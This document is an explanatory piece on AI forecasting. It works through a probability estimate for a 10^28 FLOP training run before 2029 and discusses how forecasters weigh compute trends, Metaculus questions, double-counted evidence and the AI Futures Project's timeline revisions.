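Human forecasters also underestimated AI forecasting. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. By July 2026, AI had roughly matched the baseline but hadn't clearly beaten it.

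For more distant events, we can only check today whether forecasters agree. Alexander used two AI systems to estimate the chance that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Their estimates were 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring about the AI systems' reasoning, since none of the estimates is absurd. But it is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because all three may be based on the same facts, such as the failure of 50 years of work on cold vaccines.

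Researchers might avoid the wait by testing AI on past events. They could have a model with no information from after 2015 forecast 2025, then score the ten-year forecast the same day. But later information is hard to keep out. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review of the evidence, describes searches that return articles written after the supposed date of the forecast. Telling a model to ignore later information doesn't work either. In one study, this left a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the information and models that didn't have it.

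Training a model only on text from before 2015 would solve that problem, but the model would have much less to learn from than current models do. Its results might be weak evidence of how well a current model can forecast 2035.

Waiting for real results has a similar drawback because developers replace models quickly. Metaculus ranks models only on forecasts from their first year of use, since accuracy tends to fall as their training data gets older. By the time a five-year forecast resolves, the model that made it will be several generations out of date, and forecasters will be using a successor that has no five-year record.

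## Combining the sources in one forecast

A forecaster can combine compute trends, company statements and other people's forecasts to estimate, for example, whether Epoch will list a training run of at least 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP before 2029. That threshold is about 11 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, the largest run Epoch lists now.

This wording leaves it unclear whether a model released in late December 2028 counts. Here, a model counts if its developer releases it before 1 January 2029 and Epoch's database lists it at 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP or more by 1 July 2029.

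### A first estimate

The simplest version starts from Grok 4, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in July 2025, and allows 3.5 years of growth:

- At 5× a year, Epoch's fitted trend, the record reaches 1.4 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP, 14 times the threshold.
- At 2.5× a year, the growth in sales of AI computing power, it reaches 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, only just above the threshold.

Either projection could easily be off by a factor of two, or about 0.3 OOMs. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOMs, the fast projection is 3.8 standard deviations above the threshold, so the record is almost certain to pass it. The slow projection is only 0.3 standard deviations above, which gives a 62% chance.

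The forecaster then estimates how likely each case is. If the fast case has a 40% chance and the slow one 60%, the chance of a large enough run is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 62% = 77%. If there is an 80% chance that the developer releases the model and Epoch publishes a high enough estimate, the forecast is 0.77 × 0.80 = 62%.

The 40%, 60% and 80% are judgements. No dataset supplies them, and another careful forecaster could choose quite different numbers.

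### Starting from the latest record

If the starting point is instead GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in September 2026, the projections for the end of 2028 are 4.0 × 10<sup>28</sup> in the fast case and 8.0 × 10<sup>27</sup> in the slow one. The chances of passing the threshold become 98% and 37%. With the same weights, the combined chance is 61%, or 49% after allowing for listing.

The newer starting point has lowered the forecast by 13 percentage points. The record now has to grow about 2.8× a year to reach 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP in time.

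The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value used | Range tried | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the slow case | 2.5× a year | 1.7× to 3.3× | 34% to 66% |
| Chance of being listed | 80% | 60% to 95% | 37% to 58% |
| Weight on the fast case | 40% | 20% to 60% | 39% to 59% |
| Spread around each projection | 0.3 OOMs | 0.2 to 0.5 | 47% to 49% |

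The forecast depends most on growth in the slow case, because that case's projection is so close to the threshold. The spread hardly matters, because widening it makes the fast case less likely to reach the threshold and the slow case more likely to, and these effects largely offset each other.

The question is about Epoch's estimates, so if Epoch overestimates all the largest runs by the same factor, the error affects the starting point and the outcome equally. A correction to the figure for GPT-6 Astra alone would matter more, and halving it would lower the forecast from 49% to 31%.

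### Adjusting the weights

The listed record has grown only 1.7× a year since Grok 4, slower than in either case, so the forecast needs a third case. At that rate, the record reaches 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and the chance of passing the threshold is 5%.

Recent news makes this case worth taking seriously. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than a ninth of GPT-6 Astra's total, and some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability. A company that can compete at that scale has less reason to pay for a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, however, because the claim covers only most of the year's models.

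Developers may also agree to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Labs would commit not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures on Anthropic's behalf but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay within the limit and still use far more compute in later training.

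Other evidence suggests larger runs. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, and 400,000 are due to come online for later models, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Each of these Blackwell chips has roughly the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so 400,000 of them could supply about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in an 8.6-month run at 40% utilisation. The hardware OpenAI already plans to install would therefore nearly be enough if the company devoted all of it to one long run.

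A developer could make up the difference by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, because Epoch counts operations in both formats alike. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), says Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The switch could thus take a training run past 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP without a matching improvement in the model. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, now delayed to January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

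The 80% chance of being listed also needs checking. According to Our World in Data, the seven largest listed models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. When Epoch AI searched for very large models, it reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough hardware. Anthropic was not one of them, so its runs are more likely to be missing. But in the fast case several developers would probably pass the threshold by the end of 2028, and Epoch has to list only one of their models. For the fast and middle cases together, 80% still seems reasonable.

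The discount for secrecy shouldn't apply to the 1.7× case, though. That rate comes from listed models, so it already reflects any larger runs that Epoch missed, and applying the discount would count secrecy twice.

Weights of 25% on 5× growth, 45% on 2.5× and 30% on 1.7× seem to fit this evidence better than the original two cases:

(0.25 × 98% + 0.45 × 37%) × 0.80 + 0.30 × 5% = 34%

The result rounds to 35%, well below the first estimate of 62%. Someone who expects developers to return to the old trend could reasonably stay near 50%.

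### Looking for a matching question

The next step is to see whether other forecasters have answered the same question. The closest question on Metaculus is *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022), which covers the largest training runs by each of several years and has just under 100 forecasters. They predict a quantity, so the reader has to work out the chance of exceeding 10<sup>28</sup> from the forecast curve. If the median for the end of 2028 were 8 × 10<sup>27</sup> and the upper quartile 2 × 10<sup>28</sup>, interpolating between their logarithms would give a chance of about 44%.

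Similar titles can be misleading. The list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* includes "Year: 2028 FLOPs: 10e28" at 77.5%, almost the same as the 77% calculated above. But that question is about AI models that someone has exfiltrated, or copied out of the developer's control. Its deadline is the start of 2028, and only two people had answered it. Also, 10e28 literally means 10 × 10<sup>28</sup>, or 10<sup>29</sup>.

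An older question, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* (2021), uses petaFLOPS-days instead of FLOP. One petaFLOPS-day is 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, so the threshold would be about 116 million petaFLOPS-days. Metaculus stopped taking forecasts on the question in March 2025.

The best-specified comparison is a question on another site. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is about a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP before June 2027. Its administrators will use the developer's own statement if there is one and Epoch's estimate otherwise, however uncertain Epoch considers it. If a model is released without a compute figure, they will wait for Epoch's estimate.

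GPT-6 Astra's listed compute is 6% below the RAND threshold, so a small upward revision by Epoch could settle the question without any new training run. Such a revision would be almost no evidence about whether the record will reach 10<sup>28</sup> in time. If the record were still only 10<sup>27</sup> in June 2027, it would have to grow 4.3× a year to do so.

Even a well-matched question can go unanswered. In January 2025, Metaculus annulled a question about a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold while the community's forecast was 90% (Metaculus, 2024).

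How far to move towards a matching forecast depends on what its forecasters know. If the Metaculus question did imply 44%, giving it a quarter of the weight would raise the forecast from 35% to 37%. The community has a poor record on AI questions a year ahead, so a larger weight would be hard to justify unless the comments contained evidence that the forecaster had missed.

### Counting the same evidence twice

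Metaculus users read Epoch's charts, so their forecasts may partly repeat evidence that a forecaster has already used. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and considers Epoch's trend three times as likely if a 10<sup>28</sup> run is coming as if it isn't. The odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. If Metaculus is also at 75%, treating it as separate evidence would raise the odds to 9:1, or 90%. But if the Metaculus users started at 50% and relied on the same trend, their forecast adds no new evidence, and the forecaster should stay at 75%.

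If Metaculus were instead at 80%, its odds would be 4:1. The shared trend accounts for 3:1 of that, so the users' other evidence supports odds of only 4:3, and the combined forecast should be 80%. Nobody knows exactly how much of a community forecast comes from Epoch, but reading the comments and checking whether the forecast moved after an Epoch publication can give a rough estimate.

Published projections also share sources. Epoch's 2025 study of compute thresholds put the first 10<sup>28</sup> model in 2028 in its median scenario. Epoch built that scenario from the same models and growth trends, together with forecasts from 13 of its own staff, so it isn't independent support for a higher forecast. Epoch also lowered the study's investment assumptions because they implied unreasonably high total power demand in 2030. A separate forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), expects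 45 to 148 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028. Its main dataset is also Epoch's, so it can't confirm Epoch's data, though its methods can add information.

FutureTech's research on algorithms has little bearing on this forecast because the threshold is in actual FLOP, not effective compute. Multiplying the 2.5× growth rate by algorithmic progress of 3× a year would put the record at about 10<sup>29</sup> by the end of 2028, which is far too high. FutureTech's finding that some improvements work better at larger scale is a reason for developers to attempt bigger runs, though. In a forecast of capability, citing both Epoch and FutureTech for the 3× would count their joint estimate twice.

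Grouping related evidence before weighting it helps keep one topic from dominating a forecast. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), 7 of the 15 quantitative predictions were about compute. Averaging all 15 put progress at 75% of the pace the scenario had predicted. The team preferred to average within each category first, so that the compute predictions would not dominate, and this gave 58% to 66%.

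### Recording and revising the forecast

A forecaster should write down enough for someone else to repeat the calculation and settle the question:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will Epoch's database, by 1 July 2029, give at least 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP for a model released before 2029? |
| Forecast | 35%, made in December 2026 |
| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, September 2026 |
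| Growth cases | 5× (25%), 2.5× (45%), 1.7× (30%) |
| Other inputs | Spread of 0.3 OOMs; 80% chance of listing in the first two cases |
| If Epoch stops publishing estimates | Two outside researchers, named in advance, decide |
| Next reviews | July 2027 and January 2028 |

Saving a copy of the database also helps, because Epoch revises old estimates. Ideally, someone other than the forecaster decides the outcome. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project took part in the survey of forecasts for 2025, but he also chose its scoring method and decided the outcomes. The AI Futures Project explains that he therefore agreed to stay anonymous on the leaderboard.

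Small changes in a question's wording can affect a forecast as much as new evidence. If the question required Epoch to list the model before 2029, and Epoch took three months to list it, the model would need to come out by the end of September 2028. With the original two cases, that earlier deadline would lower the forecast from 49% to 42%.

Forecasts for earlier dates can test the reasoning. A record growing just fast enough to reach 10<sup>28</sup> in time would pass 2.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> by mid-2027 and 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> by the end of that year. If the record were only 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> at the end of 2027, the same three cases would give about a 17% chance of reaching 10<sup>28</sup> in time, compared with 53% if it were 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. The forecaster should also reconsider the weights at that point, because a year of fast or slow growth is evidence about which case is right.

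Between reviews, only news that changes an input should change the forecast. A binding agreement to limit training runs would qualify, as would a developer's statement that it had started a run of several times 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A new benchmark record usually wouldn't, because developers can achieve one without using more compute.

### How other forecasters combine the evidence

The International AI Safety Report 2026 brings together research findings and forecasts for policymakers. It drew on scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Bengio and colleagues' summary describes several plausible paths to 2030 without giving their probabilities. This suits governments that need to prepare for several outcomes, but someone who needs a numerical forecast still has to assign each path a probability.

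Anson Ho of Epoch belonged to the report's writing group, and Epoch's Jaime Sevilla and the AI Futures Project's Lifland were among its reviewers. The report's conclusion that current trends are consistent with continued improvement is therefore not wholly independent of the views of Epoch and the AI Futures Project.

GATE, an economic model that Epoch released in 2025, explores how growth in compute affects automation and the economy. More chips and better algorithms raise effective compute, which allows AI to do a larger share of tasks and increases economic output. Investors anticipate these gains and decide how much to spend on further compute. The model calculates investment from its expected returns, whereas the 10<sup>28</sup> forecast assumes a growth rate. Users can change assumptions such as the effective compute needed to automate all tasks. Nobody knows that number, so GATE is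 more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting a date. It also can't predict whether a particular company will attempt a 10<sup>28</sup> run.

The AI Futures Project uses its model to forecast the dates of milestones such as the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model projects effective compute and estimates how much the Automated Coder needs. At first, it set that requirement using METR's time horizons.

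In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe two problems with this method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and people disagree about whether horizons will grow ever faster as effective compute rises. In August 2026 the team added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers at these companies. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles and extend that trend. For example, if uplift is 2×, three doublings would raise uplift minus one from 1 to 8, bringing uplift to 9×. The new methods brought the forecasts forward only slightly, but made the team somewhat more confident in them.

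*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had earlier made a larger revision, moving Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR released a new version of its measurements and results for new models, Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the required time horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. At a constant four-month doubling time, that cut brings the forecast forward by about six months. Perhaps a third of the revision therefore came from his judgement about the required time horizon, rather than from a faster measured trend.

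### When one input changes the result

A graphing error can change how accurate a forecast appears. To grade *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project compared progress on METR's 80% time horizon with the scenario's predictions. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph it had originally published, which contained an error, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario.

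The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI advance from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. Dividing the time from publication to the start of 2027 by 0.66 puts the start of that advance in late 2027, and dividing it by 1.04 puts it in late 2026. Someone relying only on time horizons would have been wrong by about a year because of the faulty graph. The team's overall estimate, based on several measures, was about 65%, which implied a start in late 2027. The team moved this to mid-2028 after allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and human labour.

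*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, relies on METR's estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. These estimates may be right but are much disputed. From them, the team concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a "Superhuman AI Researcher" before 2029, roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. By November, everyone on the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

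Assigning AI 80% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale again gives 1.7× (2<sup>0.8</sup>). Using METR's estimate of 1.4× for all developers instead of 2× for Anthropic would give 1.3×. If AI caused only half of the doubling at Anthropic, which is still more than Tadepalli's analysis suggests, the result would be 1.4×. A forecaster who already uses METR's assessment should not treat the new 2027 forecast as an independent reason to expect rapid progress.
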